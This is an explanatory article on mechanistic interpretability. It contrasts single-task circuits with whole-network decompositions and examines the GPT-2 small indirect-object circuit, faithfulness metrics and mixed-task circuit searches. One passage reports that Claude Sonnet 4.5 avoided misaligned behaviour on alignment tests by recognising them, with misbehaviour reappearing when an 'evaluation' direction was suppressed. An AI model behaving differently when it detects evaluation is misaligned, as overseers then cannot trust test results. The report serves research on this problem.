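# Circuits for a single task and decompositions of a whole neural network

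## What task circuits and whole-network decompositions are

A task circuit is a small part of a neural network that researchers identify as performing one chosen task, such as making a verb agree with its subject. A whole-network decomposition divides a network into parts meant to account for its behaviour on every input. Both belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the internal computations of trained neural networks. Most of the networks studied are transformers, the type used in current language models, which take a text and assign a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one).

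Developers design how a neural network is trained, but training determines what it computes, so anyone who wants to know how the network works has to find out afterwards. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach some other practical goal. A task circuit may well serve a practical goal without helping to predict behaviour on arbitrary inputs. Whole-network decompositions are meant to make those predictions possible.

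### The model as a graph

A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP block. An attention head moves information between tokens. It compares the current position with the earlier ones, gives them weights that sum to 1, and reads from each in proportion to its weight. An MLP block works on one position at a time and consists of neurons, each of which applies a simple nonlinear function to a weighted sum of its inputs. Heads, MLP blocks and single neurons are the model's components.

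Each component adds its output to the vector without overwriting what was already there. *Beyond Self-Attention*, a walkthrough of a small language model, shows this in a few lines of code, where each layer adds the output of its heads to the vector and then adds the output of its MLP block. A later component therefore reads the sum of everything earlier components added, so any component can directly affect any later one.

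This is why researchers can draw the model as a computational graph, with components as nodes and the paths along which one affects another as edges. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and much of this research uses, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block. With one node for the input and one for the output, that makes 158 nodes and 11,611 edges. The number of edges rises to 32,491 if each head's query, key and value inputs are separated. The query and key determine where the head attends, and the value determines what it copies. Researchers can also draw a finer graph, with a node for every neuron or for every head at every token position. A task circuit is a small subgraph of whichever graph they choose.

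### From a task to a score

"Subject-verb agreement" is too vague to experiment on, so researchers replace it with a task dataset, a set of prompts with correct answers. A prompt might be "The keys on the table", where the next word should be "are" and not "is". Researchers often pair it with a counterfactual prompt that differs only in the relevant feature, such as "The key on the table", which makes the subject singular. The best-known task of this kind asks for the indirect object of a sentence with two people in it. Researchers also need a metric, usually the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one. A logit is the raw score that the model gives a token before it converts scores into probabilities. A difference of 4 means that the model gives "are" about 55 times the probability of "is", since e⁴ is about 55. These prompts and this metric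 now define the task, so if the dataset has no questions, the experiment doesn't test agreement in questions.

To learn whether a component matters, researchers ablate it by replacing its activation (the number or vector it outputs) and record how the metric changes. The replacement can be zero, an average over many prompts, or the component's value on the counterfactual prompt. If a head writes the same vector on every prompt and later components depend on that vector, replacing it with zero may make the answer wrong, while replacing it with its average changes nothing. The counterfactual value is the most selective replacement because it alters only what differs between "keys" and "key". Later components sometimes make up for a missing one, an effect known as self-repair, so a small drop in the metric is weak evidence that the component was not contributing.

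Ablating 11,611 edges one at a time, over hundreds of prompts, takes a great deal of computation. An attribution score is a cheap estimate of the same effect. In its simplest form it is

(a′ − a) × ∂m/∂a

where a is an activation on the original prompt, a′ is its value on the counterfactual prompt, and ∂m/∂a is the rate at which the metric m changes with that activation. If the activation is 2.0 on the original prompt and 0.5 on the counterfactual one, and the rate is 0.4, the score predicts that the swap will lower the logit difference by 0.6. Two forward runs of the model and one backward pass give the scores of all edges at once. The estimate assumes that the metric responds in a straight line all the way from a to a′, and it goes wrong where the response bends, for instance where a head already gives nearly all of its attention to one token.

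Researchers then keep the nodes or edges with the largest scores, ablate everything else and run the model again. The faithfulness score compares the result with two reference points:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(G) − m(empty))

Here m(G) is the metric for the full graph, m(C) the metric when only the circuit is left intact, and m(empty) the metric when everything is ablated. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4, the empty circuit −1 and the circuit 3. The score is (3 − (−1)) / (4 − (−1)) = 4/5 = 0.8. One would expect a negative value for the empty circuit with counterfactual ablation, since a model given activations from "The key on the table" leans towards "is". Subtracting m(empty) in both the numerator and the denominator gives an empty circuit a score of 0 and the full model a score of 1. In this example, the odds of "are" over "is" fall from about 55 to 1 to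 about 20 to 1, even though the score is 0.8. The score can exceed 1 if the ablation removes components that were working against the right answer. A circuit with a logit difference of 5, for example, would score 1.2.

The formula depends only on the output, so two quite different subgraphs can both score 0.8, though at most one of them can match how the model computes without intervention. Matching that computation is a stronger property called mechanistic faithfulness, which some decomposition methods explicitly train for.

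### Parts for every input

A whole-network decomposition has no task dataset for choosing which parts to keep. The same set of parts has to reproduce the model's behaviour on poetry, code and arithmetic alike, even if most of them are inactive on any given input. The parts must also be simpler to understand than the model, since a complete list of the weights would meet the other requirements without explaining anything.

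The obvious candidates are the components that the architecture already supplies. Sharkey and colleagues report that this does not work well, because neurons are polysemantic: one neuron responds to several kinds of feature (a feature being some property of the input that the network represents). The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. A small example shows how this is possible. Take two neurons, whose activations may be negative, and three features A, B and C that seldom occur together. The network can give each feature a direction in the plane of the two activations, 120 degrees apart:

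- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.87)
- C = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later component that reads along A's direction gets 1 when A is present and −0.5 when only B or C is, and a function that sets negative numbers to zero removes the error. If A and B occur together, the reading is wrongly 0.5, but this is rare. So the network has stored three features in two neurons with only rare errors. But the first neuron responds to all three features, so no label for it would be right. A task circuit can also mislead here. On a dataset whose prompts contain A and never B or C, the first neuron looks like a perfect detector of A.

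Attention heads are no better as units, according to Sharkey and colleagues, who cite evidence that heads are also polysemantic. *Transformers Are Uninterpretable with Myopic Methods* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2023) proves that in transformers trained to match nested brackets, a single layer's attention pattern can be nearly random while the network still does the task. Its experiments also show that ordinary training reaches very different solutions to the same problem. Bracket matching is a synthetic task, so the result does not show that heads in large language models are like this, but it does show that a head's attention pattern need not reveal its role.

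Success is also harder to measure. The natural counterpart of the faithfulness score is how closely the decomposed model's predictions match the original's on ordinary text. Bushnaq points out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that the same gap in predictions can mean very different things in different models. Destroying 95% of the circuits in GPT-2 might change its output a lot. In GPT-4, the remaining 5% might be enough to get most common tokens roughly right, so a small error in the output could hide the loss of most of the structure.

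Authors use "global" for both task circuits and whole-network decompositions, which causes confusion. Some contrast it with "local" explanations of why a model made one particular decision. Sharkey and colleagues use the word this way for early work that looked at the roles of components across a class of decisions. A task circuit is global in this sense, since it is meant to cover every example of the task. Others call an explanation global only if one set of parts covers everything the model does. By that definition, a task circuit is hardly more global than an explanation of a single prompt.

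### The argument over skip-trigrams

One of the clearest statements of the case for wide scope appears in a comment thread on a 2023 LessWrong post. The post, *One-layer transformers aren't equivalent to a set of skip-trigrams*, disputed an account by Anthropic researchers of transformers with one layer of attention heads and no MLP blocks. A skip-trigram is a pattern of the form "A … B C": if A appeared somewhere earlier and the current token is B, then C becomes more (or less) likely. The Anthropic researchers had written that such a model is an ensemble of skip-trigrams and simpler two-token patterns, and that one can read tables of these patterns from the weights without running the model. If so, one would have a complete account of a network without reference to data.

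The post gives a counterexample with four strings: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The task is to predict the last letter. Knowing only one of the first two letters leaves T and F equally likely, and adding up separate contributions from each letter doesn't work either. Let a, b, c and d be the amounts by which A, B, C and D push towards T. The strings ending in T require a + c > 0 and b + d > 0, while the strings ending in F require a + d < 0 and b + c < 0, so the sum of all four would have to be both positive and negative. A single layer with two heads can still solve the task. One head attends to B whenever B is present and writes nothing. When B is absent, it attends to C or D, and writes T for C and F for D. The other head handles strings that begin with B. It attends to A whenever A is present and writes nothing; otherwise it writes F for C and T for D. This works because each head has a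 fixed total amount of attention, so attending strongly to one token leaves little for the others.

The post therefore argues that nobody can tell what one entry in the tables does without knowing which tokens tend to occur together. Its hypothetical example is a head that suggests related nouns in news articles. In Python code, the same head might attend strongly to Python keywords and write nothing, and a reader of the tables would miss that the head was off. The post ends with scepticism about any plan to understand models without reference to their inputs.

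Christopher Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, accepted the example but drew a different lesson from it. He compared skip-trigrams to proteins, which bind to one another with different strengths, so that a protein with a high affinity can block another from binding. Someone could describe such a system with a table of all the affinities, which he called the "global story", or with a table of which proteins block which in practice, which he called the "on distribution story". The table of blockers is shorter and shows what usually matters, but unlike the table of affinities, it fails when an unusual mixture of proteins turns up. Anyone who has the affinities and knows which proteins will be present can also work out the blockers, but can't work out the affinities from the blockers.

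Olah still wanted to use data. He wrote that watching a program run helps to reverse engineer it, and that telling useful skip-trigrams from bugs requires a distribution of inputs, because the weights implement both in the same way. But he also wanted explanations that hold beyond the inputs researchers studied, so that he could know whether a model would behave safely on different ones. An explanation that works on a narrow set of prompts and fails elsewhere worried him more than one that is general but incomplete.

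Olah supported this with an anecdote from the early days of Anthropic. He had studied how language models do arithmetic, using only arithmetic expressions as inputs, and soon found interesting patterns and partial explanations. When he went back to the full training distribution, the explanation no longer held. The components he thought he understood were also doing other things, "often primarily doing other things". The work is unpublished, he gave no numbers, and he called the investigation very casual. But one would expect this result from superposition, which he suspected was the cause. Others can run a similar test by finding a circuit on a narrow dataset and checking what its parts do on other data.

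One commenter applied the same argument to induction heads, Anthropic's own best-known finding. These attention heads continue repeated sequences, so after "A B … A" they raise the probability of B. Since they also do other things, the commenter asked whether the account of them was also a description of behaviour on one distribution, if a much broader one. Olah partly disagreed. Based on an informal look at many random examples, he thought that most induction heads are primarily induction heads, though they may be slightly polysemantic. He thought this would be tolerable because interference from a head's minor roles is mild. He also distinguished polysemanticity from misdescription. If a neuron labelled a golden retriever detector turns out to detect floppy ears on several breeds of dog, it does one thing and the label was wrong.

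A researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asked whether it would be just as good to train a small model on the narrow task and interpret that. He had skimmed between 10,000 and 100,000 passages of web text, and doubted that the indirect-object task was central to what a language model learns. Olah said he might even prefer the small model. Its task is its whole training distribution, so it has no unseen circuits that other inputs could activate, though it is unclear how closely such a model resembles a real one. Arthur Conmy, one of the researchers behind the indirect-object circuit, has elsewhere defended that work as generalising fairly well, and pointed to adversarial examples that his co-author found.

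Another commenter asked whether specifying a distribution merely allows a simpler description, since the function that a transformer computes exists whether or not anyone specifies one. If so, the disagreement is about how long the description has to be. A whole-network account would be preferable if anyone could make it short enough to understand, and a task circuit is short because it leaves out whatever the dataset never triggers.

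### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

By late 2025 some researchers had concluded that complete reverse engineering wasn't worth the effort. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's mechanistic interpretability team had given it up as a goal. The team's leader, Neel Nanda, had already said in an interview with Rob Wiblin, recorded that July, that he had changed his mind and now hoped to identify most of a model's concepts most of the time and fill the gaps with other methods. The team now starts from a problem in AI safety and chooses a "proxy task", a concrete test on current models that shows whether a method makes progress on that problem. It tries the simplest methods first.

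The team's main example comes from Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed misaligned behaviour 0% of the time on alignment tests because it had become good at recognising them. When researchers subtracted a "steering vector", a direction in the model's activations associated with being evaluated, the rate rose to roughly 8%. They had derived the best vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and it did at least as well as directions from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few learned features. The researchers did this without a full account of what was going on inside the model, and they did not need a task circuit either, so the pragmatic programme is not a defence of circuit research in particular. Google DeepMind also holds work on very small language models to a higher standard, and names GPT-2 small, the model in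 which task circuits are usually studied, as an example.

Google DeepMind's complaint about sparse autoencoders bears more directly on whole-network decompositions. The team spent much of 2024 on them and measured progress by approximation error, meaning how much is lost when the learned features replace the real activations. Zero error would have been a major success, but nobody could say how much a smaller error was worth. In concrete tests, the team's prediction that classifiers built on these features would hold up better on unfamiliar data proved largely false, although the features did help discover things nobody had thought to look for. The team also lists obstacles to full understanding, including superposition across layers, self-repair, and persistent approximation error. It treats ambitious work as one bet among several, to be judged by results on tasks.

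Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, replied in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that the goal of fully understanding how networks work is still worth pursuing. He pointed to progress towards simpler and more rigorously faithful circuits, including his own group's work on sparse models. His first reason for wanting mechanistic understanding is that it makes it much easier to find out what is actually going on. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post objected to the demand for practical benefits in advance, because Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their theories would be useful for. The commenter is right about Newton and Darwin, but the argument gives researchers no way to tell a slow success from a failure. The team's experience with approximation error shows how long researchers can go without knowing which they have.

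A proxy task is itself a narrow distribution, so Olah's worry about narrow distributions still applies. Google DeepMind tells researchers to keep asking what happens when they test on different data. It gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, which would do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception.

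## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

The indirect-object circuit is the most studied task circuit in a language model. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the indirect object. A simple rule gives this answer: list the names so far (Mary, John, John), cross out any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. They claimed to have found the attention heads that carry out this rule.

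### The prompts and the metric

Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 sentence templates, each in two versions. In the ABBA version the indirect object comes first, as in the sentence above, while the BABA version begins "When John and Mary". They filled the templates with 100 English first names and a short list of places and objects. Every name, place and object is a single token, so that corresponding words have the same position in all prompts with the same template.

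The main metric is the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". Over 100,000 prompts it averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. But the probability of the right name averaged only 49%, because about half of the probability went to words other than the two names, which the logit difference doesn't measure.

To ablate a head, Wang and colleagues replaced its output with its average over prompts with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Susan gave a drink to". These prompts have the same grammar as the original ones but no right answer. The average was taken separately for each template. An ablated head can therefore still signal that a name should come next, but not which name. Averages over the original prompts would still have contained the information that a name occurs twice,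 because every one of those prompts repeats a name.

### Path patching

Ordinary ablation shows whether a head matters, but not through which other heads it acts. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate a head's direct effect on one destination from the effects that pass through other heads. Suppose the question is whether head h directly affects the input of head r:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on the three-name prompt, and save all activations.
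2. Run the original prompt again with h's output from the three-name prompt. Hold every other head at its original output, but let the MLP blocks recompute. Save the input that r would receive.
3. Run the original prompt once more, give r the saved input, and let everything after r respond normally.

The change in the logit difference measures how much the path from h to r matters. The path can also end at the final logits. Wang and colleagues began there and worked backwards. They first found the heads that directly affect the logits, then the heads that affect those heads, and so on. They averaged each measurement over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

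### What each head does with the example sentence

Researchers label heads by layer and number, counting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9. In the example sentence, the circuit starts at "went", where two previous token heads (2.2 and 4.11) record that the word before was "John". At the second "John", three duplicate token heads (0.1, 0.10 and 3.0) attend back to the first one and record its position. Four induction heads (5.5, 5.8, 5.9 and 6.9) record the same information by attending from the second "John" to "went", which the previous token heads have marked as the word that follows a "John".

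This information is now stored at the second "John", but the model makes its prediction at the final "to". Four S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10; S stands for the subject, John) move the information there by attending from "to" to the second "John". Their output changes the queries of the three name mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) so that these heads attend less to John. The name movers then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

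To check that name movers copy names in general, Wang and colleagues multiplied a name's vector by a head's weights and looked at which tokens the result favoured. The input name was among the top five more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. They also found that the S-inhibition heads mainly pass on the position of the first "John" rather than the name itself. Reversing only the position information took the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, while reversing only the name information took it to 1.77.

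The remaining heads don't fit the simple rule. Two negative name movers (10.7 and 11.10) attend to names and lower their logits. Wang and colleagues guess that this protects the model from being confidently wrong. Eight backup name movers became important only after the researchers ablated the three regular ones. That ablation lowered the logit difference by just 5%, and the cause of this self-repair is still unclear. The number eight is partly arbitrary, because the researchers included only unclassified heads whose effect exceeded 2%.

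The circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, though the conference abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* gives 28. Wang and colleagues put the circuit's size at 1.1% of the model, counting each head at each token position as a separate node. The 26 heads are 18% of the model's 144 heads.

The heads can't do the task alone either. The circuit contains no MLP blocks because Wang and colleagues left them intact throughout their search. When they ablated all MLP blocks after the first layer, the logit difference fell to −1.1, meaning the model gave John the higher logit.

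### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

With all other heads ablated, the circuit's average logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, which gives a faithfulness score of 87%. This score is the circuit's average divided by the model's, without subtracting the result for an empty circuit. A much smaller circuit of 13 heads, which left out the backup and negative name movers and the less clear-cut duplicate token and induction heads, did about as well. So Wang and colleagues could not conclude from a good faithfulness score that they had found the whole circuit.

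They therefore added two criteria. Suppose that a model has two separate mechanisms for a task and either is enough. A circuit with one of them is perfectly faithful, but it gives half the explanation. Completeness requires the circuit C and the model M to behave alike even after one removes the same heads K from both:

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every subset K of C

where F is the average logit difference. In the example, removing the known mechanism leaves the circuit with nothing and the model with its second mechanism, and the gap reveals the omission.

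A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested only some of them. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps. But when they built subsets one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference, so the circuit is incomplete by their own test. One of these subsets combined two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head, and they could not explain why that combination mattered.

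Minimality requires every head to contribute something. Because heads can stand in for one another, the test allows the researcher to remove some others first. For each head v there must be a set K for which

|F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)|

is large. Without any S-inhibition heads, for instance, the circuit has a logit difference of 0.24, and putting back 8.10 alone raises it to 1.01. All 26 heads passed, but the bar was low. The least important backup heads changed the result by only about 1% of the original logit difference.

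### What the circuit owes to the researchers' choices

Each of these results depends on choices that had reasonable alternatives, and most of those choices also change what the circuit is supposed to explain.

| Choice | What Wang and colleagues did | What the circuit would have to explain after a change |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Compare two people already named | If any next word counts: why the model outputs a name at all |
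| Templates | 15 templates, two people, one-token names | With longer names: how the model assembles a name from several tokens |
| Metric | Logit difference between the names | With the probability of "Mary": also why "Mary" beats words such as "him" |
| Ablation | Averages from three-name prompts | With zeros: also the parts that write the same thing on every prompt |
| Node size | Whole heads at chosen token positions | With edges: which earlier outputs each head uses. With neurons: what the MLP blocks contribute |
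| Parts left intact | MLP blocks and normalisation | If ablated too: everything those parts do for the task |

GPT-2 small's measured accuracy also depends on the metric. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) compares only the two names and reports 463 errors in 42,584 prompts, or about 1%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7%, probably because it counts other next words as errors.

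Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured how much such decisions change the faithfulness score. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same ablation method. They then kept the indirect-object circuit fixed and varied the test. Scores were much higher when they ablated edges outside the circuit rather than nodes outside it. Replacing activations with those from a single three-name prompt gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, though the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Scores also fell when they stopped distinguishing between token positions. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges at particular positions but tested it by ablating nodes. The test that matches their description gives a median score well above 100%, which means that the circuit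 typically favours the right name more strongly than the full model does.

The percentage also depends on whether one averages before or after dividing. If the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1 and the circuit's are 3 and 1, averaging first, as Wang and colleagues did, gives 2/2.05, or 98%. Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives 538%, because the second prompt alone scores 1,000%. Miller and colleagues found some real prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent, and higher scores for BABA prompts than for ABBA prompts. The 87% therefore combines prompts on which the circuit's logit difference is too large with prompts on which it is too small, and the score on a single prompt can be very different.

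Miller and colleagues argue that the right ablation method depends on what counts as part of the task. Their example is a tiny transformer compiled from a written program, so its algorithm is known exactly. It outputs the proportion of earlier characters that are "x". One edge supplies an attention head with only the positions of the tokens, which are the same in every input. Replacing the edge's activation with one from another input therefore changes nothing, which suggests that the edge is not in the circuit, whereas replacing it with zero destroys the position information, which suggests that it is. The edge belongs in the circuit if working out positions is part of the task, but not if the task takes positions for granted. For the indirect-object circuit, they recommend replacing activations with zeros if the task includes the decision to output a name, and with averages if that decision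 is taken as given.

### Formal tests

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, evaluated circuits with statistical tests instead of asking how high a score should be. They applied three strict tests to six circuits from earlier research. The indirect-object circuit failed all three, while the two circuits from compiled models with known algorithms passed them all.

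The equivalence test compares the circuit with the full model one prompt at a time. If the two are equivalent, each should do better on about half of the prompts. The indirect-object circuit did better on 24%. This was still the best result among the four circuits found in trained models, as the others did better on only 3% to 10%. The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining model's performance is still statistically related to the full model's. It was, so some of the relevant information lies outside the circuit. For minimality, Shi and colleagues added random, presumably useless paths to the circuit and checked whether its own edges mattered clearly more than these. Some did not, and removing about 20% of the edges has little effect on faithfulness. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that every head is of some use, because a useful head can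 have many connections that don't matter.

The circuit did better in comparisons with random subgraphs, where it was significantly more faithful than subgraphs 90% of the model's size. This rules out chance as the explanation for the circuit's score, but the test is not demanding, because even a large random subgraph can easily miss an edge that the task needs. Removing the circuit also did more damage than removing the same number of edges from the rest of the model.

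Shi and colleagues removed parts of the model by replacing their activations. Strangely, when the replacements came from prompts with other names, removing the entire model did less damage than removing just the circuit. This didn't happen when the replacements were zeros. They conclude that a circuit can't be judged only by the damage its removal causes.

### New prompts for the same circuit

If the model finds the answer by ruling out repeated names, it should make more errors when both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the one in which John gives something away. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original prompts. Adding a sentence about John instead lowered the error rate to 0.4%, so the longer prompt did not cause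 the errors. Studying the circuit led them to this weakness, though they concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

They had tested only the full model on these prompts. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit on 200 similar prompts of each kind. The table shows the average logit differences, with the circuit's score relative to the model's in brackets.

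| Prompts | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 (0.90) | – |
| Mary occurs twice | 2.12 | 2.72 (1.29) | 1.62 (0.77) |
| Mary occurs three times | 1.23 | 3.17 (2.59) | 0.97 (0.79) |

The circuit should fail on the new prompts under the rule it supposedly implements, but it does far better than the full model. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation. On the original prompts, the second "John" is the only repeated name, so it is the only word whose path to the duplicate token heads belongs to the circuit. The test ablates the paths from all other words. When Mary also occurs twice, the duplicate token heads therefore don't receive that information, and the circuit rules out only John. Head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model, but more than twice as much to "John" in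 the circuit.

They then searched for circuits on the new prompts using Wang and colleagues' method. They found the same 26 heads, with 10 edges added to the original 110 where Mary occurs twice and 20 added where she occurs three times. They read this as surprisingly good generalisation. That is fair for the heads, which seem to keep their roles. It is harder to say that the whole explanation generalises, because both names are now repeated and crossing out repeated names no longer determines an answer. They leave open exactly how the model chooses between the two names, but they found that it does better when Mary comes first and that head 2.2 attends mainly to whichever name came first.

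The order of names already matters on the original prompts. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt. For every head, they looked for the smallest contributions from earlier components whose removal would make the head stop attending where it did. They then grouped the circuits by similarity. GPT-2 small's circuits separated cleanly into an ABBA group and a BABA group, while those in Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, grouped by template wording instead.

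Many heads appear in both of GPT-2 small's groups but receive different information in each. For example, the inputs to name mover 9.9 point in partly opposite directions in the two groups. In BABA prompts, earlier heads mark Mary as the second item in a pair, which is why 9.9 attends to her name. In ABBA prompts, Mary comes first, so 9.9 relies instead on vaguer cues about parallel structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive. The grouping doesn't depend on them, and it means that Wang and colleagues' circuit, which they built from averages over both orders, merges at least two ways of doing the task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) goes further by varying the indirect-object prompts along several dimensions.

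### Why researchers chose this task

Wang and colleagues chose the task because it is "linguistically meaningful and admits an interpretable algorithm". That is a sensible way to choose a first case, but it makes a readable result more likely from the start. Later researchers have similar reasons. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* uses the task because the answer is one token and therefore easy to score, the templates vary in controlled ways, and earlier findings are available for comparison. Each new study adds to those findings, which makes the task more attractive for the next study.

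The other circuits that Shi and colleagues took from trained models perform similar tasks. One continues a repeated sequence, another fills in the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function, and a third completes "from the year 1289 to the year 12" with a later year. The model can do all of these tasks, and the answer is always the next token. For the Python and year tasks, as for the indirect object, researchers can also write a counterfactual prompt by swapping a few tokens. These conditions are harder to meet when the task is writing a summary or deciding whether to refuse a request, because there is no single token to score and it is unclear which small change to the prompt would remove only the relevant feature. The known circuits therefore provide little evidence about what share of a model's behaviour has a small circuit behind it. This share matters a great deal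 for Sharkey and colleagues' goal of using interpretability to predict behaviour on arbitrary inputs.

Researchers also select which prompts to study within a task. Franco and colleagues, for example, traced circuits only for prompts that the model answered correctly. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, in contrast, examines whether circuits can also explain the model's errors.

Wang and colleagues argue in their defence that a clearly defined task in one model can serve as a model organism, like the fruit fly, which biologists study to learn things that hold for other species. The circuit's later history supports this for methods. The work produced path patching and led to the discovery of backup name movers and of heads that push against the right answer. Miller, Shi and Nainani could find faults in the circuit only because Wang and colleagues had specified it down to individual heads and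 token positions.

The defence gives less support to Wang and colleagues' broader claim that their work is evidence that large models can be understood mechanistically. Fruit flies are useful because much of their biology recurs in other animals, but whether this circuit recurs in other models is an empirical question. The circuits in Pythia-160M already vary in different ways. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next larger model in the family, Wang and colleagues again found that a small number of heads directly affected the output, but some of them didn't attend to either name.

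## Changing and mixing the prompts that define a task

Wang and colleagues averaged their measurements over prompts in both name orders, and automated circuit searches do the same on a larger scale. They compute an attribution score for every edge on every prompt, average each edge's scores over the dataset, and keep enough of the top-ranked edges for the circuit to reach a set level of faithfulness, usually at least 80%. Rai, Geva and Yao point out in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that this procedure can only return one circuit. It doesn't check whether the model processes all the prompts in the same way.

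Suppose half of the prompts in a dataset depend on edge p and the other half depend on edge q. Each edge scores 1.0 on the prompts that depend on it and 0 on the rest. A third edge, r, scores 0.4 on every prompt. The averages are 0.5 for p, 0.5 for q and 0.4 for r, so a circuit of two edges would consist of p and q, which never matter on the same prompt. The averages would be the same if p and q both scored 0.5 on every prompt, so you can't tell from them whether the prompts use one mechanism or two. Averaging can also hide a mechanism. If only a tenth of the prompts depended on q, its average would be 0.1 and it would rank below r. An edge that helps the right answer on half of the prompts and hurts it equally on the rest would average zero.

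### Two tasks in one dataset

To see whether this happens in practice, Rai and colleagues combined prompts from two tasks in one dataset. They used the indirect-object task, addition ("10 + 50 ="), the completion of repeated sequences, and entity binding, in which the model must track which object is in which box. For example, if the medicine is in box D and the rose is in box C, the right answer for box D is "medicine". For each pair of tasks, they searched for one circuit on 600 prompts of the first task, one on 600 prompts of the second, and one on 600 prompts split evenly between the two. They ranked edges with EAP-IG, which refines the attribution score by averaging the gradient over several points between the counterfactual and the original prompt, and kept 5% of the model's edges in each circuit. They then tested each circuit on 200 new prompts from each task.

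These are the faithfulness scores for addition and entity binding in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta with 8 billion parameters:

| Circuit found on | Score on arithmetic | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| 50/50 mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The arithmetic circuit does worse on entity binding than an empty circuit would, and the entity-binding circuit is nearly useless for arithmetic. The circuit from the mixture does at least as well on each task as that task's dedicated circuit, although it is no larger. Of its edges, 28% occur in both dedicated circuits, 15% only in the arithmetic circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. The mixture circuit therefore looks like a combination of the two circuits rather than a more general mechanism that both tasks share.

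Since all three circuits are the same size, these figures also mean that the mixed circuit retains only 43% of the arithmetic circuit's edges. Its arithmetic score doesn't drop, so more than half of those edges aren't needed, at least when others replace them. Circuits of this size have edges to spare, since 5% of Llama's roughly one million edges is about 50,000. Fitting two tasks into a circuit of 50 edges would presumably be harder.

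With EAP-IG, Rai and colleagues found the same pattern in all ten combinations of model and task pair. No mixed circuit scores below 0.46 on either of its tasks, while dedicated circuits score below 0.30 on the other task in 13 of 20 cases. In GPT-2 small, the sequence-completion circuit scores −0.47 on the indirect-object task, and the mixed circuit scores 0.63 on both tasks. The mixture doesn't have to be even, since the mixed GPT-2 circuit does as well on indirect-object prompts as a dedicated circuit once they make up 40% of the dataset. Ablating every edge directly, instead of estimating its effect from gradients, gives the same pattern in GPT-2.

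The pattern is less consistent when the search uses EAP, the simple attribution score based on a single gradient. It appears in seven of nine pairs, and the pair in the table is one of the exceptions. Its mixed circuit scores 0.71 on arithmetic but 0.08 on entity binding, so the search effectively picked one task. Rai and colleagues therefore claim only that a search can merge two mechanisms without the faithfulness score revealing it. They also infer that two tasks use different mechanisms when each task's circuit does badly on the other. This inference is convincing for arithmetic and entity binding, but less so for arithmetic and sequence completion, where Llama's sequence-completion circuit scores 0.55 on arithmetic.

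### Variants of a single task

Even a dataset for one task could unintentionally mix prompts that the model handles differently. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of their four tasks: 7 for the indirect object, 17 for entity binding, 5 for arithmetic and 3 for sequence completion. A variant might change the complexity (three people instead of two), the syntax (passive instead of active) or the domain ("Person X" and "Person Y" instead of names). Some of these changes are bigger than they look. The passive prompt ends "John was given a drink by", and the right answer is still Mary, but she now gives the drink instead of receiving it.

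They searched for a circuit on each variant and tested it on others that differ in only one respect. For a circuit Cᵢ found on variant i and test prompts Dⱼ from variant j, the shortfall is

f(Cⱼ, Dⱼ) − f(Cᵢ, Dⱼ)

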